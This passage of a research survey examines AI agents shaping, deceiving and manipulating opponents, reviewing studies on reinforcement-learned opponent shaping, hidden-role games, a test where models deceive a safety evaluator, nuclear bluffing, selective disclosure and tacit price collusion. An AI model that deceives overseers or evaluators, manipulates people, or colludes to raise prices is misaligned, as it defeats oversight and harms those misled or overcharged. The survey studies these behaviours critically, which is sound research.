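The last step makes shaping possible. If a move lowers the shaper's score in the first episode but makes the opponent more generous by the fourth, the training rewards it. An agent that updates after every episode is not rewarded for such a move.

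Both players ran gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model from 2024 with about two billion parameters. They gave each move as a single token and wrote no reasoning. The model learned the strategy over tens of thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. It did not work the strategy out from a description of the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. In chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 3 and the second earns 1. If both swerve, each earns 2, and if both go straight, each loses 5. The table shows average payoffs per round after training for these two games and a third, matching pennies.

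| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The shaper got almost the highest possible payoff in all three games. It did about as well when Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the training against opponents that started out either more cooperative or less cooperative.

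A control experiment tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information, by giving one of two ordinary learners a count of past outcomes in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner with the count seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but it lost 1 to 3 when different action labels changed the opponent's starting tendency.

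### How much the trained shaper shows

The opponent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is surprisingly low, since it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. By then the opponent hardly ever defected, so it probably had few chances to learn that defecting would earn it more.

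A learner using multiplicative weights wouldn't have this problem. It scores each action by what that action would have earned, and defecting would have earned one more point in every round. The learner would soon defect almost all the time and hold the shaper to about 1 point per round. The shaper's success therefore depends heavily on how its opponent learns. A low-regret opponent also wouldn't keep losing at matching pennies, where playing at random guarantees an average of zero.

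Another limitation is that each test paired the shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside. In the prisoner's dilemma, the finished shaper almost always defects, which is a poor way to get a new opponent to cooperate. Much of the steering may have come from gradual changes in the shaper's play during training rather than from a plan the finished model could repeat.

Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. If both hunt hares, they earn 1 each. Ordinary learners hunted hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 5.88 and its opponent 2.86, compared with 1 each for ordinary learners. However, the experimenters had raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which partly explains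 why it cooperated.

Piche and colleagues got cooperation without changing the payoffs. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes several open language models greedy, and that the resulting agents could exploit gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting. They then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that replaces the usual measure of how well an action turned out with

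$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k.$$

Here $A^i_t$ is how much better than expected the action in round $t$ turned out for player $i$, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The term reinforces actions that help the opponent when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the opponent when the agent has recently done badly. The trained agents cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy players. One of them, with its weights frozen, also steered a still-learning opponent towards cooperation. This is better evidence of a reusable steering strategy than ShapeLLM provides, although the strategy again came from training.

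### Prompted models against fixed patterns

Tests of prompted models mostly use bots, simple programs that follow a rule. A model can exploit a bot with a fixed pattern just by predicting its moves, without influencing them.

The largest of these tests is in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120B played rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots in games of 300 rounds. These models were among the strongest at the time, but newer ones have since overtaken them. Seven of the bots had a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would beat the other player's last move, and followed it 90% of the time. The comparison group was 411 people who had faced the same bots in an earlier experiment.

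The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. No model or group of people could exploit the most complicated pattern. gpt-oss-120B won less often as the games went on, perhaps because it struggled to use a long history.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model has noticed a pattern, though. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) argues that a win rate mixes pattern recognition, planning and luck. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), for example, models typically scored between the mid-50s and low 60s over 16 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a bot that alternated between defecting and cooperating. A player who always defects would score 64 without noticing the alternation, so even these high scores don't show that the models noticed it.

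Rock-paper-scissors is a better test because no single move is always best. Against a bot that cycled through its moves, the Claude models in the same experiment (Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4) did best, Llama 3.3 70B did moderately well, and Mistral Large did worse and was less consistent. Swapping which move beats which slowed the weaker models, so they were probably relying partly on memorized knowledge of the standard game.

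### Opponents that respond

One of Georgousis and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors bots adapts to the other player by choosing whatever beats that player's most frequent move so far. Playing against it is the closest these experiments come to a test of steering. The bot's rule is close to fictitious play, the learning rule in the first proof that steering a learner can be NP-hard. But rock-paper-scissors is small and zero-sum, so looking one round ahead is enough to play well.

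If a player has played rock most often, the bot will play paper, so the player should play scissors. Scissors keeps winning until it becomes the player's most frequent move. The bot then switches to rock, and the player should switch to paper. A player who sees this can win nearly every round, but all the models scored much closer to zero against this bot than against the cycling one.

The newer models in Wang and colleagues' experiment did somewhat better. The other eight bots in the experiment predicted the player's next move from patterns in past moves and played to beat it. The two hardest of these bots exploited people and gpt-oss-120B, who would have done better by playing at random. They didn't exploit the Gemini models or GPT-5.1, but those models did barely better than random play would have, even though a player who tracked the bots' rules could have won easily.

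Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best programs for the Gemini models tracked how the opponent's next move depended on its previous one, and the program for GPT-5.1 tracked more detail. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent played each move. None of the programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent was modelling the player in return. A player that ignores this possibility can't deliberately create a pattern for its opponent to learn.

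These programs are only hypotheses about how the models choose. The instructions may also have contributed to the result. The people were told that each bot's strategy was fixed, and the models' prompts were based on the same instructions. An adaptive bot does follow a fixed rule, but a player told that the strategy is fixed may look for a repeated sequence rather than a reaction to its own moves.

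### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models have not been reliably better at exploiting simple bots. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 against two rock-paper-scissors bots. The first repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its previous one. The second repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its previous one beats. The table shows the player's wins minus the bot's.

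| Player | Bot that repeats after a win | Bot that repeats after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.33 | −6.33 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 5.33 | −6.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 (extended thinking) | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| People, on average | 2.01 | 6.42 |

The second bot should be very easy to beat because it repeats its move after a loss, so the player can keep winning by repeating the winning move. People often do this out of habit, which may be why they did well. DeepSeek-R1 lost by 20 rounds, perhaps because it expected a beaten opponent to try something else. The models' figures are all multiples of a third, which suggests that each model played each bot only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

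Georgousis and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from turning on extended thinking. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, examined the reasoning of OpenAI models and found no attempt to adapt to the other players.

A program that directs a language model's attention to its opponent can help. *SAGE* (2026) describes one that has the model classify its opponent and choose its play accordingly. In Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the model alone steadily lost ground to an opponent that always bid a card matching the prize. With the program, it steadily gained ground. The program was less dependable in Liar's Dice, where it misclassified two types of opponent.

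### When a belief doesn't guide the move

A model that predicts its opponent correctly may still choose the wrong move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for this failure inside three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B). The models played two-action repeated games, a simplified form of poker, and a word game with hidden roles. In the repeated games, the opponent chose between its actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer.

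The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to estimate facts such as the opponent's probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it chose a move. They also asked the models to state the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four out of five comparisons.

The information was less reliable when a model had to combine several steps. If the opponent was one of two types with different habits, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "blue" and "red" rounds. The models also got worse at updating on new evidence, and the correlation between their internal updates and the correct ones fell by more than half within ten rounds. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, for example, the correct update after seeing A is to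 double the odds of the first type.

Sobotka and colleagues then changed the internal estimate directly by adding the direction found by the probe to the network's activity. If the estimate drives the choice, the model should start playing as it would against an opponent with the new habits. In the repeated games, play shifted as expected in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20B in poker, it did so in only about 50%.

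The order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. A model often gave the best response to the estimated strategy a probability above 0.9 when it was the first action in the prompt, but the probability was lower and varied widely when it was the second. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play more than altering the internal estimate did, but it didn't consistently increase their payoffs.

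There are two reasons not to read too much into this gap. In the repeated games, the prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, so the models couldn't write down a prediction and then work out a reply. Also, a probe can find a direction that predicts a fact but isn't the one the network uses to decide, so changing that direction may have a weak effect even if the network does use the fact.

### An internal push away from equilibrium

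*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a case where the choice of direction made a large difference. The study tested four models from 2024, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, in 50-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, when asked for a move without reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with a copy of themselves, while the 8B model nearly always defected. The prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium, so the larger models didn't have to compute it.

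To see how the decision formed, the researchers translated the network's activity after each layer into a probability for each action. In the 8B model, defection was more probable after each of the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 near the end, and the last layer lowered it to 0.39. In the 70B model, this probability also rose late, to 0.97, but fell only to 0.82. In Qwen2.5-72B, it also reached 0.97 and ended at 0.59.

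Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move the 8B model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.925 by setting the activity along a single direction at one layer. When they extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got a different one that had hardly any effect in the same test. This supports the worry about the direction in Sobotka and colleagues' experiment.

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" appear to trigger the late rise, which disappeared when "Circle" and "Square" replaced them. The larger models then cooperated only about a third to a half of the time. Changing the payoffs or removing the game's name didn't have this effect.

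Two of the paper's larger claims are less convincing. The first is that the size of the last layer's correction matches how the models play when they reason step by step. The 70B model had the most cooperative final reading, yet it reached the equilibrium almost exactly when it reasoned. The second claim, that the models can play equilibria but the mechanism suppresses this ability, fits poorly with the paper's own test on 48 random games with neutral labels. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

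Equilibrium play also differs from manipulation, and an agent that shapes its opponent's behavior may deliberately avoid the single-round equilibrium. The mechanism can stop a model from acting on its incentives, even when the prompt spells out the equilibrium.

### Which step fails

The strongest prompted models in these tests can usually detect a fixed pattern, and they find simple ones faster than people do. But they seem to miss that an opponent is responding to them. Steering depends on that response, so a model that doesn't detect it has no reason to work out a plan.

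Larger games are also harder to compute. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to solve games solved 83% of those with three actions per player, even when the prompts were padded to the length of twelve-action prompts. It solved only 7% of real twelve-action games, so prompt length can't explain the drop. But the adaptive bots play a game with three actions, and a short calculation is enough to beat them.

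Open models that answer without reasoning most clearly fail to act on correct predictions. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also lists gaps between what language models know and what they do as a weakness in their poker play. Letting a model reason seems to help when a word such as "Cooperate" biases it towards one action, but it didn't help DeepSeek-R1 against the bot that repeats its move after a loss.

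The experiments with trained agents make a lack of basic ability a less likely explanation, because even a model with two billion parameters can take part in shaping an opponent after enough training. A direct test of prompted agents would have them play a small game against an opponent with a known learning rule, ask them to predict that opponent's next move, and compare their own moves with the best plan. *Poker Arena* (2026) does part of this for poker by scoring how well a model reads its opponent separately from whether the model then changes its play.

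## Experiments in games with talk: bluffing, lying and persuading

If players can talk, an agent may be able to influence an opponent without first giving up any payoff. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff and it commits nobody to anything. Examples include CICERO's promises in *Diplomacy* and the claim "I'm innocent" in a social deduction game such as Mafia, where some players hide their role and the others try to identify them.

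### When to believe cheap talk

A listener has reason to believe cheap talk if the speaker wants nearly the same thing. In the standard model, which Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, the speaker knows a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears the speaker's message and then chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{speaker}} = -(a - \theta - b)^2, \qquad U_{\text{listener}} = -(a - \theta)^2.$$

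The listener wants $a$ to equal $\theta$, while the speaker wants it to be higher by $b$. Suppose $b$ is 0.1. The listener can't trust an exact figure, because the speaker would exaggerate it, but a vaguer message can be honest. For example, the speaker could say "low" when $\theta$ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The listener then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When $\theta$ is exactly 0.3, the speaker would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two actions. Below that point the speaker does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high", so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

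This stops working once $b$ reaches 0.25, and the listener should then ignore the speaker. Social deduction games are close to this case. Every Mafia member wants to pass for a villager, so a bare claim of innocence carries no information. Players must rely instead on details that somebody can check, or on whether a player's story stays consistent.

### Lying in a single conversation

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) turned this model into a conversation about restaurants. Maya, a consultant, knows that Alex wants authentic food and that the restaurant Luau serves it. But she earns a 20% commission if Alex goes to Coco, a more commercial place. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B took turns as Maya, and a model from another developer played Alex. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

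When the prompt told Maya to deceive Alex, most of the models succeeded almost every time. Without that instruction, three of the four models deceived Alex in most trials if Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see their past consultations, and Claude did so in 85%. When Alex trusted Maya less, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama tried to deceive Alex in at most half of trials, but those attempts succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

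These success rates are a weaker measure of skill than they appear, because the experiment set Alex's level of trust in advance, which made part of the deception unnecessary. Maya earns her commission whatever the food is like, so an Alex who knew about it would have little reason to listen to her.

In Pham's other game, a model that knows it is misaligned faces a safety evaluation by another model and can confess or deceive the evaluator. All four models chose deception every time, even when not instructed to. But the prompt named deception as one of the two options, so they didn't have to think of it. All except Llama fooled the evaluator every time. Llama faced GPT-4o, while the other three faced Llama, so Llama may have done worse only because its evaluator was better.

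*The Secret Agenda* (2025) also tests a single lie. A prepared transcript puts the model in the sixth round of a game based on Secret Hitler. The model is the hidden Fascist leader, and the other players are demanding to know its allegiance. This setup cleanly tests whether a model will lie, but it can't show whether the model could have kept its role hidden for the first five rounds.

### Among Us

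In the video game *Among Us*, crewmates on a spaceship complete tasks while impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players. Every player ran Llama 3.2, a model from 2024.

Milkowski and Weninger had Gemini sort the agents' deceptive statements into falsehoods, omissions and equivocation. Equivocation, which is vague language that misleads without being false, made up 91.2% of the statements, and falsehoods made up 2.2%. Impostors won more often than crewmates, but the amount of each kind of deception didn't predict who won.

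The 91.2% figure probably includes a lot of ordinary vagueness. The categories have no label for honest speech, and the comparison by role covers crewmates as well as impostors. About 98% of statements were directives, such as a suggestion to check a room, and equivocation was most common in games with a high share of directives. Equivocation also rose with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But longer games have more ejections and more talk of every kind, so game length could also explain the rise.

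Talk may also matter less in *Among Us* than what the impostors do. For *Lies We Can See* (August 2026), Ahn, Kim and colleagues built a version of the game in *Minecraft*, where agents that process images walk around a three-dimensional world and see one another. They reported 192 matches, each with two impostors and six crewmates. All eight players in a match ran the same model, either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B.

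Ahn and colleagues labelled 23 kinds of deception, such as pretending to do a task, killing only when nobody is watching, and inventing an alibi. Physical deception contributed more to winning than verbal deception did. When they compared a wider set of models, the clearest difference between winners and losers was how well the impostors imitated ordinary crewmates. Some successful models, however, relied mainly on verbal lies.

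Changing an agent's memory, planning or prompt also changed how often impostors won with the same model. Impostors that could see only what was in front of them made no kills in ten games. A poor result in a game like this can therefore come from the software around the model and have little to do with how well the model lies.

Agents can use persuasion techniques without anyone suggesting them. In *Among Them* (2025), which covers 640 games between eight models, the agents used 22 of the 25 techniques the researchers looked for, without any prompt about manipulation.

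### Secret Hitler

In the five-player version of *Secret Hitler*, three Liberals face a Fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor, who draw policy cards in secret and enact one. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three have been enacted. A player who enacts a fascist policy can claim the cards left no other choice, so the others can't be sure from one such policy that the player is a fascist, and a good liar can go undetected for many rounds.

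*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five open models over at least 100 games each, with one model playing against four bots in every game. The table shows how often each model won in each role, alongside results for experienced people playing one another online.

| Player | As a Liberal | As the Fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
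| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B (reasoning) | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| People | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Bauer concludes that the models can't sustain deception, despite a 97% win rate. The win rate can be that high partly because Hitler doesn't have to lie much. Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable Liberal at the table until somebody nominates him, and language models are good at being agreeable. The Fascist has to manipulate the game more actively, and most of the models did worse in that role.

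Bauer measured sustained deception separately, by having Llama 3.3 70B read the public record of the game after each round and guess the hidden player's role. Deception scored 1 if the guess was "Liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if it confused the Fascist with Hitler, and 0 if it was right. The average score fell steadily for all five models. Some decline is inevitable, because the judge has no evidence in the first round and will answer "unknown", which counts as a success. But the reasoning models also sometimes revealed their plans by including parts of their private reasoning in the public chat.

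The bots are a bigger problem for the win rates. They choose whom to support using reputation scores, which they update from other players' actions, such as the policies those players enact. Nothing a model said in the chat could have changed the bots' votes, so the win rates measure how well the models hid their roles through their actions and provide almost no evidence about persuasion.

Llama 3.3 70B's low score as the Fascist also depends on its setup. By default, Bauer's agents wrote out their reasoning before each action and kept a memory of earlier reflections. Without either, Llama won 55.2% of its games as the Fascist, close to the human figure. Adding only the written reasoning lowered this by 23 percentage points. Bauer suggests overthinking may have confused the model.

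### Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia has no policies or tasks, so players have little to go on except conversation and votes. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people recruited online. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two Mafia members from each game's transcript. It found at least one in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people.

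A gap of six points is too small to support that conclusion. The detector read each game up to four times, once for every day of play, producing 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if these were independent, the gap would be smaller than its standard error of about seven points. The human games also had slightly fewer players, so a random guess would have been right more often in them. Allowing for this reduces the gap to about four points. On the fourth day the gap reversed, with the detector catching 78% of the models and 62.5% of the people, although only 17 games lasted that long.

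The transcripts also differ in length. In the study, model games averaged roughly 29,500 words and human games about 430. People who type six words at a time may give themselves away more or less than agents who write paragraphs, and the comparison can't separate this effect from skill at deception.

Werewolf is the same game with a different theme. The Decoder reported on a Werewolf benchmark from the company Foaster in which GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. As a werewolf, GPT-5 had a "manipulation rate" of 93% on both the first and second days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi K2's from 53% to 30%. So some models do get worse at keeping up a deception as a game goes on, as Bauer found, but GPT-5 didn't.

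### Models, opponents or measures

Some of the disagreement between these experiments surely comes from differences between the models, since GPT-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.2. But the choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the models and the game stay the same. In Bauer's experiment, R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model, won more often than any other model, but it and the other reasoning model were worse than the rest at hiding their roles from the judge.

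Win rates are hard to compare across games because the rules favour one side. The Mafia won 173 of 240 seven-player games in *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, July 2026), while the villagers won about 71% of eight-player Werewolf games in *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, July 2026). The Mafia agents weren't necessarily better liars than the werewolves, because the villagers in the Werewolf games included a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect someone.

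Counting lies has the opposite weakness, because a lie that nobody believes counts as much as one that decides the game. A judge who reads the transcript comes closer to measuring success, but the judge isn't the player the liar was trying to fool. The categories are also uncertain. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (November 2026), a study of Chinese Werewolf, warns that its measures of trust and deception were inspired by earlier research, but that this research doesn't validate them for language models.

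A more direct approach is to ask the listeners what they believe. After every public message, Karpov and colleagues copied each living agent's conversation and privately asked the copy whom it suspected. The questions never entered the real game, and the Mafia won about as often with the questioning as without it. In a batch of 30 games with a DeepSeek model, the agents voted for their top suspect 86% of the time, so the answers are some guide to how the agents act.

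In one game, six players remained and only two of them suspected a villager called Gray most. The number rose to four after Logan, a Mafia member, criticised Gray's account of the first night. After Finley, the other Mafia member, sent a similar message, all five of the other players suspected Gray most, and they then voted Gray out. A win rate would have recorded only the result, and a lie count might have missed the episode because criticism isn't a false statement.

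The method is still reliable only if each question is asked several times. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at the same point in a game, 47% of pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the disagreement came during introductions and at night, but a single change of suspect could easily be noise.

Fauchard and colleagues changed one player's goal and left everything else the same. They used Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. When they told one member of the village team to help the werewolves, the villagers won much less often. The largest drop was 57 percentage points, when the saboteur was the Seer. The saboteurs' private reasoning differed clearly from that of loyal players, but their public messages hardly differed. This is better evidence of effective concealment than the Mafia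 detector provides, because the experiment shows that the hidden goal made the other players lose games.

### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed *So Long Sucker* in 1950. Four players build alliances to capture one another's chips, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. In January 2026, Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reported 146 games between Gemini 3 Flash, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Games with more chips are longer and more complex. The table shows the share of games each model won.

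| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

Apart Research's main result is a "complexity reversal", in which Gemini rose from 9% in the simple game to 90% in the complex one, while gpt-oss-120B fell from 67% to 10%. It concludes that simple tests underestimate how well models can manipulate. But the models played the simple game in silence and the complex game with talk. When both games included talk, the two models were about level in the simple game and Gemini was far ahead in the complex one.

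The silent games raise a more serious doubt, because Gemini went from 9% to 70% without talking. Most of its improvement could therefore reflect better planning in long games. Talk may have helped it further, but judging by the percentages, each seven-chip condition seems to have had only ten games, so the difference between 70% and 90% would be two wins.

According to the author's post about the experiment, *So Long Sucker*, Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later declared the bank closed. When four copies of Gemini played one another, they didn't use the bank and agreed to take turns. The author infers that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with its equals. That could be right, but the author also cites the fact that each copy won about a quarter of the games, which isn't evidence of fairness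 because four identical players would each win about a quarter however badly they treated one another.

The paper's division of the models into liars and "bullshitters", which don't keep track of the truth at all, is even less convincing. The paper classes gpt-oss-120B as a bullshitter partly because the model never used an optional tool for private thoughts, yet the same results list nine cases in which its private thoughts contradicted its public statements. Kimi used the tool most and won hardly any games, and the author acknowledges that it struggled to keep track of the board.

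### Threats in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) separated what models said from what they did more cleanly. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Every turn, each leader chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model chose its signal and action at the same time, so a mismatch can't be the result of a later change of plan. That was a possible explanation for false declarations in the sustainability game.

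Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini only 50%. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the conflict became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) quotes one case in which Claude reasoned privately that its rivals expected restraint because of its earlier responses, and that a sudden escalation would exploit their mistake. This is decent evidence of a deliberate strategy, at least on that turn.

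Models with more frequent mismatches didn't win more often. Gemini won four of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 six and Claude eight. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot more. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

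Payne's most dramatic example is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns against Gemini, then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. But its signal on that turn matched the action it chose, and a random accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. If GPT-5.2 misled Gemini, it did so by not carrying out earlier threats, and it may have held back out of ordinary caution.

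The simulation also collected each model's signal and action separately and allowed them to differ, so the models didn't have to discover that they could bluff.

### Choosing which facts to reveal

A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. In the MindGames task, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, and the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C because it lacks four of the nine relevant facts. It would choose B if it learned all four, but A if it learned only a particular two. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold the ones that favour B.

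In one example, the target likes fast AI development and public trust, and dislikes weaker safety controls. The persuader can truthfully explain that option A speeds up development and option C weakens safety controls. But if the persuader also mentions that option B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target will choose B.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and 124 people on this task. The target was a bot that answered questions honestly, volunteered no information and always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in some games but had to ask about them in others.

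| Persuader | Could see what the target knew and valued | Had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

When o3 was given the information, it was much better than people at working out what to say. When it had to ask for it, it did no better than chance, which Moore and colleagues put at about 10%. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), so it often revealed facts it should have withheld. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) found the same pattern with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

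In these results, o3 could compute a manipulative strategy well but failed to notice what information the strategy required. That failure may have other causes, such as a limited ability to plan over several steps or difficulty with a bot that gave so little feedback.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people who had a financial incentive to follow the target's assigned values. o3 now succeeded 51% of the time when it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders. People may have volunteered the information that the bot had withheld, or o3 may have swayed them with rhetoric, which had no effect on the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 completed games in which the target's first choice didn't fit its assigned values, which left only 35 to 62 games in each condition.

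In a final experiment, Moore and colleagues let the targets keep their own values and measured whether the targets' real beliefs changed. o3 again outperformed human persuaders, and its lead was statistically significant when it could see the target's views in advance. An agent that talks to customers or voters will often have that advantage, because it may already hold a record of what they have said and bought.

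## Observations from markets run by AI agents

Sellers can profit at their customers' expense without misleading them if they all keep their prices high. Economists call this collusion, whether or not the sellers have agreed to it. In several simulated markets, language model agents have colluded without anyone suggesting it.

Only some collusion is manipulation in this report's sense. If three sellers agree on a minimum price and all keep to it, none of them has misled the others. But a seller that proposes a minimum price it plans to undercut is deceiving the others. Punishing a rival's price cuts until the rival stops is a form of opponent shaping. Traders who agree on false bids in an auction are jointly misreporting to a mechanism.

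### Two sellers that can't talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion.

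Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{100\,e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

units, so a lower price wins customers both from the competitor and from people who would otherwise buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (the Nash equilibrium) | 22 | 22 |
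| Both charge 1.92 (what a monopolist owning both would charge) | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, Firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Firm 1 gains about 7 per period by undercutting. But if Firm 2 responded by charging 1.47 from then on, Firm 1 would earn about 12 less per period than before the cut. A believable threat of retaliation can therefore keep prices high without any agreement.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, around the start of 2024. Both prompts led to prices above the equilibrium. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, led to an average price of 1.69. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and the profit-focused prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

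The wording of the prompt also affected profits in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should leave the bidders with almost no profit. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stated that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it stated that higher bids win more often.

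Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language model firms specialised in different products without exchanging messages.

### High prices without a plan

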